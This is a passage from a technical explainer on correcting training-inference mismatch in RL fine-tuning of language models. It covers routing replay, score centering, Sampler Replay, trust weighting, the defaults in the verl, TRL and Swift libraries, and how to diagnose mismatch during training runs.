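$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{z_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{z_j}}$$

Here $I_i$ is 1 if the sampler chose expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $z_i$ is the trainer's rating of that expert. Because the ratings come from the trainer, the router can still learn from the gradient.

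The researchers measured the effect on four models. A token is extreme here if its two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two.

| Model | Extreme tokens per million | With replay | KL divergence | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 254 | 5.8 | 0.00137 | 0.00070 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,250 | 216 | 0.00406 | 0.00117 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 98 | 1.1 | 0.00103 | 0.00050 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 17 | 0.7 | 0.00037 | 0.00019 |

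Replay eliminates at least 90% of the extreme tokens, which a mask such as IcePop mainly targets. It removes a smaller share of the overall divergence, about 50% to 70%.

Ma and colleagues call discarding mismatched data a workaround and argue for fixing the cause of the mismatch. In their runs on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch, GRPO training collapsed at step 60 without correction and at step 105 with truncation. With replay, it remained stable for all 180 steps. The best replay checkpoint averaged 71.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for truncation. Adding truncation to replay lowered the score to 70.1%, so the remaining mismatch did not seem to need correction. Each score comes from a single run.

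The overhead of replay depends on the software. Ma and colleagues measured 3.45% more time per token, plus a few gigabytes of ordinary memory on each machine. *Relax* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training engine, reports that replay made each step 32% longer in verl but only 1.9% longer in Relax, where the data transfer overlaps with other work. Replay cut the log-probability mismatch by about 38% in both systems, but rewards followed the same path with and without replay, so the mismatch was not limiting training, at least in that run.

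Replay becomes complicated if the sampler receives new weights partway through a response. The sampler normally reprocesses the existing text with the new weights, which may select different experts. Training on the first part of the response then requires the old expert choices, but the sampler wrote the second part after recalculating the first part with the new ones. One training pass cannot reproduce both. Ma and colleagues suggest three solutions:

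- training on the two parts separately, which repeats some computation
- making the inference engine reuse the old choices when it reprocesses the text, which is hard to implement
- continuing from the old cached values, which may lower the quality of the new text

Marek and Ryabinin point out that even identical kernels do not remove staleness. Routing replay alone was also not enough in Zheng and colleagues' long runs with an 8-bit sampler, described earlier.

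Marek and Ryabinin also cite the report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, which describes runs that diverged even though the team tried to minimize the mismatch and used a BF16 sampler. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the final model still scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

### Score centering

Score centering leaves the mismatch in place and removes the drift it causes, by subtracting the sampler's average score, $\bar{s} = \sum_v q_v s_v$, from the score of each sampled token. The loss for a token $y$ with advantage $A$ is

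$$L = -A\Big(\log p_y - \sum_v \mathrm{sg}[q_v]\,\log p_v\Big)$$

where sg tells the software to treat the sampler's probabilities as constants.

In the two-token example, the trainer's scores of 0.1 and −0.9 average 0.09 under the sampler's probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Subtracting this average gives 0.01 and −0.99, so the expected update for a constant reward is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

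Exact importance weights also remove the drift, but they multiply the rare token's score by 10, so a single rare token contributes −9 to the update, compared with −0.99 under score centering.

The formula requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3, whose vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, storing these for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most probable tokens at each position, a set $H$, and assume that the rest follow the trainer's distribution, rescaled to the correct total. The trainer's scores average to zero over the whole vocabulary, so the sum over the remaining tokens follows from the sum over $H$:

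$$L = -A\Big(\log p_y - \sum_{v \in H} \mathrm{sg}[q_v - \gamma\, p_v]\,\log p_v\Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the sampler's total probability for the tokens outside $H$, divided by the trainer's total for the same tokens.

Training time was within 1% of that for the other corrections. The researchers measured this with their own inference software. vLLM and SGLang can also report the most probable tokens, but Marek and Ryabinin did not measure how much doing so slows them down.

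In their experiments, 128 tokens and even 32 worked as well as the full vocabulary. But the approximation did worse than the exact version when Aghajohari and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K with a 4-bit cache in the sampler. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was about 0.40 with the exact version and 0.24 with the 128-token version.

Marek and Ryabinin acknowledge both limits mentioned earlier. Score centering still measures the signal on the sampler's choices, so they recommend adding importance weights when samples are very stale. Their main results also come from short responses and deliberately severe mismatches.

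### Sampler Replay

In November 2026, Aghajohari and colleagues proposed a different goal. Users receive answers from an inference engine, so they argue that training should improve the sampler. The correct update would then use the sampler's own scores:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\phi \log q(y)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the sampler's weights. The responses already come from the right distribution, so they need no reweighting. The difficulty is that the inference engine cannot compute gradients, and the trainer's scores are only an approximation of the sampler's.

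Sampler Replay improves the approximation by copying the sampler's intermediate results into the trainer. The inference engine saves its hidden states, which are the vectors passed from one layer to the next, and its logits, the raw outputs that determine the probabilities. At each layer, the trainer replaces its own hidden state $h_p$ with

$$h_p + \mathrm{sg}[h_q - h_p]$$

where $h_q$ is the sampler's. The value of this expression is exactly $h_q$, so the next layer starts from the sampler's numbers and errors cannot build up from layer to layer. The gradient ignores the term in brackets and flows through the trainer's own calculation. The trainer treats the logits the same way, and in mixture-of-experts models it also replays the sampler's expert choices.

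Replaying the logits alone turns out to be the same as score centering over the full vocabulary. Let $e_y$ be a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the trainer's logits is $e_y - p$, and its average under the sampler is $q - p$. Score centering therefore gives

$$-A\big[(e_y - p) - (q - p)\big] = -A\,(e_y - q)$$

With replayed logits, the trainer's probabilities become $q$, so the ordinary loss directly has the gradient $-A(e_y - q)$. In the two-token example, the centered scores of 0.01 and −0.99 are those the sampler would compute.

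The two methods differ in the earlier layers, where score centering still uses the trainer's hidden states. The researchers created a mismatch by adding noise to the sampler's weights, which let them compute the sampler's true gradient. They then compared each method's gradient with the true one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Late in training, the similarity in the first layer was 0.76 for Sampler Replay, 0.43 for score centering and 0.37 for score centering with truncation.

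### A weight based on hidden states

Even with replay, the trainer's gradient can be unreliable for tokens on which the two models computed very different hidden states. Activation trust weighting reduces the influence of those tokens. It takes the largest cosine distance $d_t$ between the two models' hidden states at any layer and gives the token the weight

$$w_t = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_t}{\tau}\Big)$$

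With $\tau = 0.1$, a distance of 0.04 gives a weight of 0.6, and a distance of 0.1 or more gives zero. The rule is therefore a gradual token mask, and the method still discards some tokens.

However, the rule gives zero weight to different tokens than a mask on probability ratios would. In one batch of responses, 80.5% of the tokens that received zero weight had a mismatch ratio of at least 1, so truncated importance sampling would have kept them at full weight or more. The rule can also avoid the drift that IcePop leaves. The hidden states used to predict a token depend only on the text before it. If the distance is computed from those states, every possible next token gets the same weight, and the replayed scores still average to zero.

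Aghajohari and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The sampler used 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, and they ran each method with three seeds. After 600 steps, Sampler Replay with trust weighting solved 55.9% of held-out puzzles, and score centering solved 45.6%.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the two methods performed equally well, but score centering reached that level sooner. Sampler Replay collapsed without trust weighting. The researchers consider this setup somewhat unrealistic because quantizing the cache without the usual precautions cut the base model's accuracy from 37% to 4% before training began.

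Adding truncation to score centering slowed learning on Sokoban and in two mathematics experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base. In the 30B experiment, the model trained with both did not improve at all. But adding truncation did help on the Countdown puzzles with an 8-bit sampler.

Sampler Replay needs far more storage than score centering. One Sokoban batch of 256 responses can produce 370 gigabytes of hidden states, which the system keeps in ordinary memory or on a local disk. The system moves this data while the processors are computing, so training was still about as fast as with score centering. The current software supports only samplers that fit on one processor, and the researchers have not tested it in a fully asynchronous system.

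The threshold $\tau$ also needs tuning. The experiments used values from 0.1 to 1 with quantized samplers, but 0.001 or 0.0001 with stale ones. Such strict thresholds shrink every update, and the researchers acknowledge that the smaller steps may explain part of the benefit with stale samples.

### Which model should training improve?

The answer determines what counts as a correction. Suppose that in the two-token example, responses with the rare token earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and changing the weights shifts both models' logits equally. The rare token has probability $p = 0.1$ under the trainer and $q = 0.01$ under the sampler, so the gradient of the average reward is $p(1-p) = 0.09$ for the trainer and $q(1-q) = 0.0099$ for the sampler.

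| Method | Average update toward the rare token |
|---|---|
| Exact importance weights | 0.09 |
| Cap of 2 | 0.018 |
| Score centering | 0.0099 |
| No correction | 0.009 |

Exact weights give the correct update for improving the trainer, and score centering gives only a ninth of it. If a team instead wants to improve the sampler, score centering is correct and a cap of 2 makes the update almost twice as large as it should be. This may be why truncation interfered with score centering when the sampler was quantized.

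Qi and colleagues also argue that the inference engine matters most. They use "deployment gap" for the performance lost when weights tuned for the training engine run in a different one, and note that importance sampling cannot close it. In their tests, the only corrected BF16 run that stayed stable reached 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for FP16. But that run also learned slowly, so the deployment gap may not explain the whole difference.

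The case for the sampler depends on the inference engine used in training also serving users. A team might generate training responses with a 4-bit cache to save time, then release the model in BF16. The 4-bit errors would then be absent from the released model, and the BF16 trainer could be the better target.

Staleness complicates both views, because nobody intends to deploy the old sampler. The goal is to improve its next version, which will have the trainer's current weights. A team that wants to improve the sampler therefore still has a reason to weight tokens by the update ratio $\rho$, which measures the change in weights, but no reason to weight them by the mismatch ratio $k$. Li, Zhou and Lan's discrepancy-lag correction already separates the two ratios in this way.

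## How can a training team choose a rule and check that it works?

Developers of large models have chosen different rules. DeepSeek drops wrong answers that have become improbable under the trainer. The Ling Team trained Ring-1T with IcePop and a range of 0.5 to 5, and Zhao and colleagues list GLM-5 among IcePop's later users. Cognition masked whole responses when it trained SWE-grep. For Ring-2.6-1T, the rule is IcePop in the model card but KPop in the technical report. Each rule was good enough in one system, usually alongside other changes, such as DeepSeek's reuse of the sampler's expert choices, so another team still has to test the rule on its own model.

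### Library defaults

A team that uses an open-source training library may be applying a rule it didn't choose, because libraries have different defaults. In TRL, correction is on by default whenever vLLM generates the responses, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. It is off by default in verl's configuration code and in Swift.

| Library | Correction by default | Default rule once correction is on | Ratio for a whole response |
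|---|---|---|---|
| verl | off | cap the whole-response weight at 2 | product |
| TRL | on with vLLM | drop responses with a ratio above 3 | one ratio, type not specified |
| Swift | off | none; the team picks one of four modes, with a limit of 2 | geometric mean |

The TRL entry describes the development version that followed release 1.6.0. Hugging Face's overview describes truncation as the default, but the parameter list sets the default to masking whole responses. A team that reads only the overview would expect every response to stay in the update.

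The example configuration in *Rollout Correction*, verl's usage guide (Li, 2025), weights single tokens. If the correction settings are otherwise left empty, verl weights whole responses instead. A long response can then get a weight near zero, such as the 0.002 calculated earlier, and contribute almost nothing to the update without being counted as discarded.

The same name can also refer to different rules:

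- **Masking whole responses.** A limit of 2 on the product rejects long responses in which every token is only slightly mismatched. Swift's limit of 2 applies to the geometric mean and would reject almost nothing in practice.
- **A lower limit in TRL.** With a lower limit of 0.5, TRL's masking modes drop a token or response with a ratio of 0.1, while its truncation modes raise the weight to 0.5. Raising small weights made training fail with all three seeds in Yu and colleagues' test of a similar change to CIS.
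- **Token masking in verl.** IcePop sets a token's weight to zero but still counts the token when it averages the loss. verl's separate rejection option removes the token from the average too, which gives the remaining tokens more weight.
- **DeepSeek's rule in Swift.** Swift compares the current trainer with the sampler's recorded probabilities. If those are missing, it uses the trainer's old probabilities, so the rule detects staleness but no longer detects the mismatch.

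Limits are also easy to misread. Hugging Face gives 0.5 as an example limit for DeepSeek's rule. With that limit, the rule drops a wrong answer only if the geometric mean of its ratios is below 0.61. verl's preset for the geometric mean rejects any answer with a mean below 0.999.

### Checking the records

Before measuring anything, a team has to save the probability the sampler used for each token. In verl, this requires turning on a separate setting. It is equally important to compare the sampling settings and token IDs in the sampler and the trainer, because a wrong setting can look like a severe mismatch or hide one completely.

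Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors probable tokens. If the sampler and trainer use different temperatures, the metrics can show a large mismatch or none at all, depending on which probabilities the sampler records. Suppose both engines give two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, but the sampler draws at a temperature of 0.5. This squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.988 and 0.012. If the sampler records these new values and the trainer still uses a temperature of 1, the rare token's ratio is 8.2 even though the engines agree. If the sampler records the values from before the temperature change, both ratios are 1 and the metrics show no mismatch, even though the batch contains only about an eighth of the rare tokens it should.

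The average uncapped ratio can reveal another error. Exact ratios average 1, but if top-p sampling excludes tokens that make up 5% of the trainer's probability, the average falls to 0.95. Li's example code warns only when the average is below 0.5 or above 2, so it would miss this. But an average slightly below 1 doesn't prove there is an error, because a small batch may contain none of the rare tokens with large ratios.

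The team should pass token IDs directly from the sampler to the trainer, without converting them to text and back. It should also check whether dropout is on. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the model during training, so the trainer gives different probabilities to the same text on each pass. TRL has a setting to disable it.

### Measuring the mismatch before correcting it

verl and Swift can both log mismatch metrics without changing the update. Li recommends starting this way to see how large the difference is. But training without a correction can ruin the model: Ma and colleagues' uncorrected run collapsed at step 60. It is safer to generate a few batches, score them with the trainer and make no updates. The weights are then identical, so any remaining difference is mismatch. The team can repeat the measurement at later checkpoints.

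During training, the team should log the mismatch ratio $k$ and the update ratio $\rho$ separately. This adds little computation because the team needs to calculate $k$ only once per batch, as *a geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* points out.

verl's bypass mode makes this separation harder. It compares the sampler with the current trainer, so its metrics combine mismatch and staleness after the first update. Li recommends bypass mode for efficiency and starts with PPO's clip as the only protection. In the VeXact experiments, reward fell to about 0.4 with that combination.

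Bypass mode can also make a correction look active when it isn't. With PPO's clip, verl may compute importance weights for its logs, but it doesn't apply them to the loss, because that would correct for the mismatch twice. A configuration file can therefore list a cap of 2 on the weights that has no effect on training.

### Choosing a rule and testing its limit

Li bases the choice on how severe the difference is and how long the responses are. A negligible difference needs no correction. Li suggests token truncation for moderate differences, such as those from slightly outdated samplers, and truncating or masking whole responses for severe ones, such as those from old stored data. When responses are long, a filter on the geometric mean, with or without token truncation, avoids the bias against long responses.

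Two results are reasons for caution about the advice on severe differences. In Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts runs, a mask on the product of token probability ratios rejected 95% of responses. Token truncation, which Li recommends for milder cases, kept training stable in Marek and Ryabinin's runs even with an 8-bit sampler and a 4-bit cache.

Token truncation with a cap of 2 is therefore a sensible first test, since it keeps every token and several teams have tried it. The measurements can suggest what to test next:

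| Measurement | Next test |
|---|---|
| A few responses contain most of the mismatch | add a length-normalized response filter |
| A mixture-of-experts model has rare extreme ratios that change between passes | reuse the sampler's expert choices, or try IcePop |
| A quantized sampler produces the same errors on every pass | score centering |
| The update ratio accounts for most of the difference | send new weights to the sampler more often |

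A team can compare limits without training by applying each one to the same saved ratios. This shows how many tokens or responses each limit would drop, along with their advantages and the lengths of the dropped responses.

This also catches limits set on the wrong scale. The K2 and K3 scores are nearly equal for small gaps, but Li lists typical limits of 2 to 2.5 for a response's mean K2 and 0.001 to 0.01 for its mean K3. At a mean K2 of 2, log-ratios are typically about 2, which means the two engines' probabilities differ by a factor of about 7. Switching from K3 to K2 at the suggested values would therefore make the limit at least 200 times looser.

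The team then needs to compare the limits that pass this check in training runs with the same data, batch size and learning rate, preferably using several seeds. The runs should be long, since IcePop failed late in training with a 4-bit cache. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes the choice of limits as largely ad hoc without a mismatch-free run for comparison. Such a run is practical for a small model, as the paper's GRPO experiments with Qwen3-1.7B used one machine with eight H100 GPUs. But a limit that works for a small dense model may be wrong for a large mixture-of-experts model.

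### What each signal can miss

No single measurement is enough to monitor a run:

| Signal | Useful for finding | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-ratio | a general shift between the engines | gaps that cancel, and rare extreme tokens |
| Largest log-ratio | isolated errors | many small gaps |
| Effective sample size | a few samples that dominate the update | bias |
| Share discarded, by response length | a rule that favors short or long responses | responses kept with weights near zero |
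| Share discarded, by sign of advantage | a rule that mostly removes right or wrong answers | bias in the samples that remain |
| Gradient norm | sudden instability | a slow decline in reward |
| Held-out accuracy | whether the model is really improving | the cause, and small changes on a short test |

A team should measure the trainer's divergence from the sampler, because an average KL estimate that ignores the sampler can miss a failure. In the VeXact paper's run that recomputed old probabilities, the estimate compared the current trainer with the trainer before the update, and it stayed nearly flat while reward fell by half. In the bypass run, the estimate used the sampler's probabilities and rose noticeably. The team should also use K3 or absolute log-ratios as well as K1, because positive and negative values can cancel in the K1 average. This cancellation made K1 even lower in the failing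 recomputation run than in the mismatch-free run.

The gradient norm also spiked late in the recomputation run, only after reward had begun to fall. In the REINFORCE runs, reward and gradients became unstable at the same time. A stable gradient norm is therefore weak evidence that a run is healthy, especially if the rule rejects many responses, because rejections can shrink the gradient.

Warning levels can also fail. Li's example code warns when the effective sample size is below 0.3 of the batch, the standard deviation of the weights is above 1, or the KL divergence is above 0.1. If the software caps weights at 2 before computing the first two, their warnings may never appear. Weights between 0 and 2 cannot have a standard deviation above 1, and their effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, is at least half their average. With an average weight of 0.9, that fraction cannot fall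 below 0.45, so it never reaches the 0.3 warning level. Both measurements should therefore use uncapped ratios.

The KL warning level is also high, at more than 60 times the 0.0015 that Ma and colleagues measured in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Uncorrected training of a fine-tuned version of that model collapsed. A team would do better to set its warnings relative to the values it measured before training.

The discard metrics can also miss discarded tokens. verl reports a rejected share only when its separate rejection option is on, so this metric does not count tokens that IcePop sets to zero. The guide defines another metric, the share of low ratios, using the inverse of the upper limit as the cutoff. With IcePop's upper limit of 5, the cutoff would be 0.2, and the metric would miss tokens with ratios between 0.2 and 0.5. A team that uses IcePop should count the zero weights directly.

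A training team can check whether the rule is undoing GRPO's centering by counting discarded samples with positive and negative advantages separately. The average advantage of the remaining samples should stay close to zero. If it rises, the rule is removing too many wrong answers.

Held-out accuracy is the closest measure of what the team wants, but it is noisy and slow to measure. The VeXact researchers tested their small models every 50 steps. On a test with 30 problems and one answer per problem, the standard error can be as high as 9 percentage points, so a real decline could go unnoticed for several tests. The team should run the test in the inference engine that will serve users.

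### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a team rejects responses whose product is outside the range 0.5 to 2. Reward is still rising, but the rule has begun to reject more responses, almost all of them long. One possible cause is that the model is writing longer answers, so small gaps add up over more tokens. Another is that the mismatch is growing late in the response, where Zhao and colleagues found wider gaps.

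The next table compares the two causes, again assuming that log-ratios are independent and normally distributed. Short responses have 1,000 tokens. The spread is the standard deviation of the log-ratio.

| | Before | Longer answers | Growing mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of long responses | 8,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Spread in the first 1,000 tokens | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Spread in later tokens | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0146 |
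| Short responses rejected | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Long responses rejected | 48% | 65% | 65% |
| 8,000-token responses rejected | 48% | 48% | 65% |
| Mean K3 in later tokens | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00011 |

The rejection rates for short and long responses are identical in the last two columns because doubling the length and widening the later gaps have the same effect on the product. A team therefore cannot tell from these rates which of the two is the cause.

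Three checks can separate the causes:

1. **Compare responses of the same length.** The team measures rejection only among responses of, say, 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. The rate stays at about 48% if the answers have merely become longer, and rises to about 65% if the mismatch is growing.
2. **Compare the same positions.** The team tracks mean K3 or the mean absolute log-ratio for tokens 4,000 to 5,000, including those in rejected responses. These values stay constant in the first case and rise in the second.
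3. **Separate mismatch from staleness.** Long responses take longer to generate, so in asynchronous training they may contain text from older weights. If $\rho$ has spread out but $k$ has not, the samples are more outdated and the engines are no further apart.

The geometric mean's rejection rate is a poor substitute for the first two checks, because a fixed range can accept more long responses even if the gap per token is the same. The second check avoids this problem by comparing the size of the gaps directly.

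Either cause can be present while reward is rising. The model can keep improving on problems with short solutions while the rule discards most long solutions. A mismatch can also grow for a long time before reward falls. In the VeXact paper, the 30B model trained with vLLM improved for 280 steps before its reward fell.

If the cause is length, the team should replace the product with token weights or a length-normalized score, then check the rejection rate at several lengths and test accuracy on problems that need long answers. If the mismatch is growing, the team should look for its source, for example by making the trainer reuse the sampler's expert choices or by running the sampler at higher precision for a few batches. A looser limit would only let more badly matched responses into the update. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is not enough, since Dong and colleagues found that training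 could collapse again once the feedback loop had begun.
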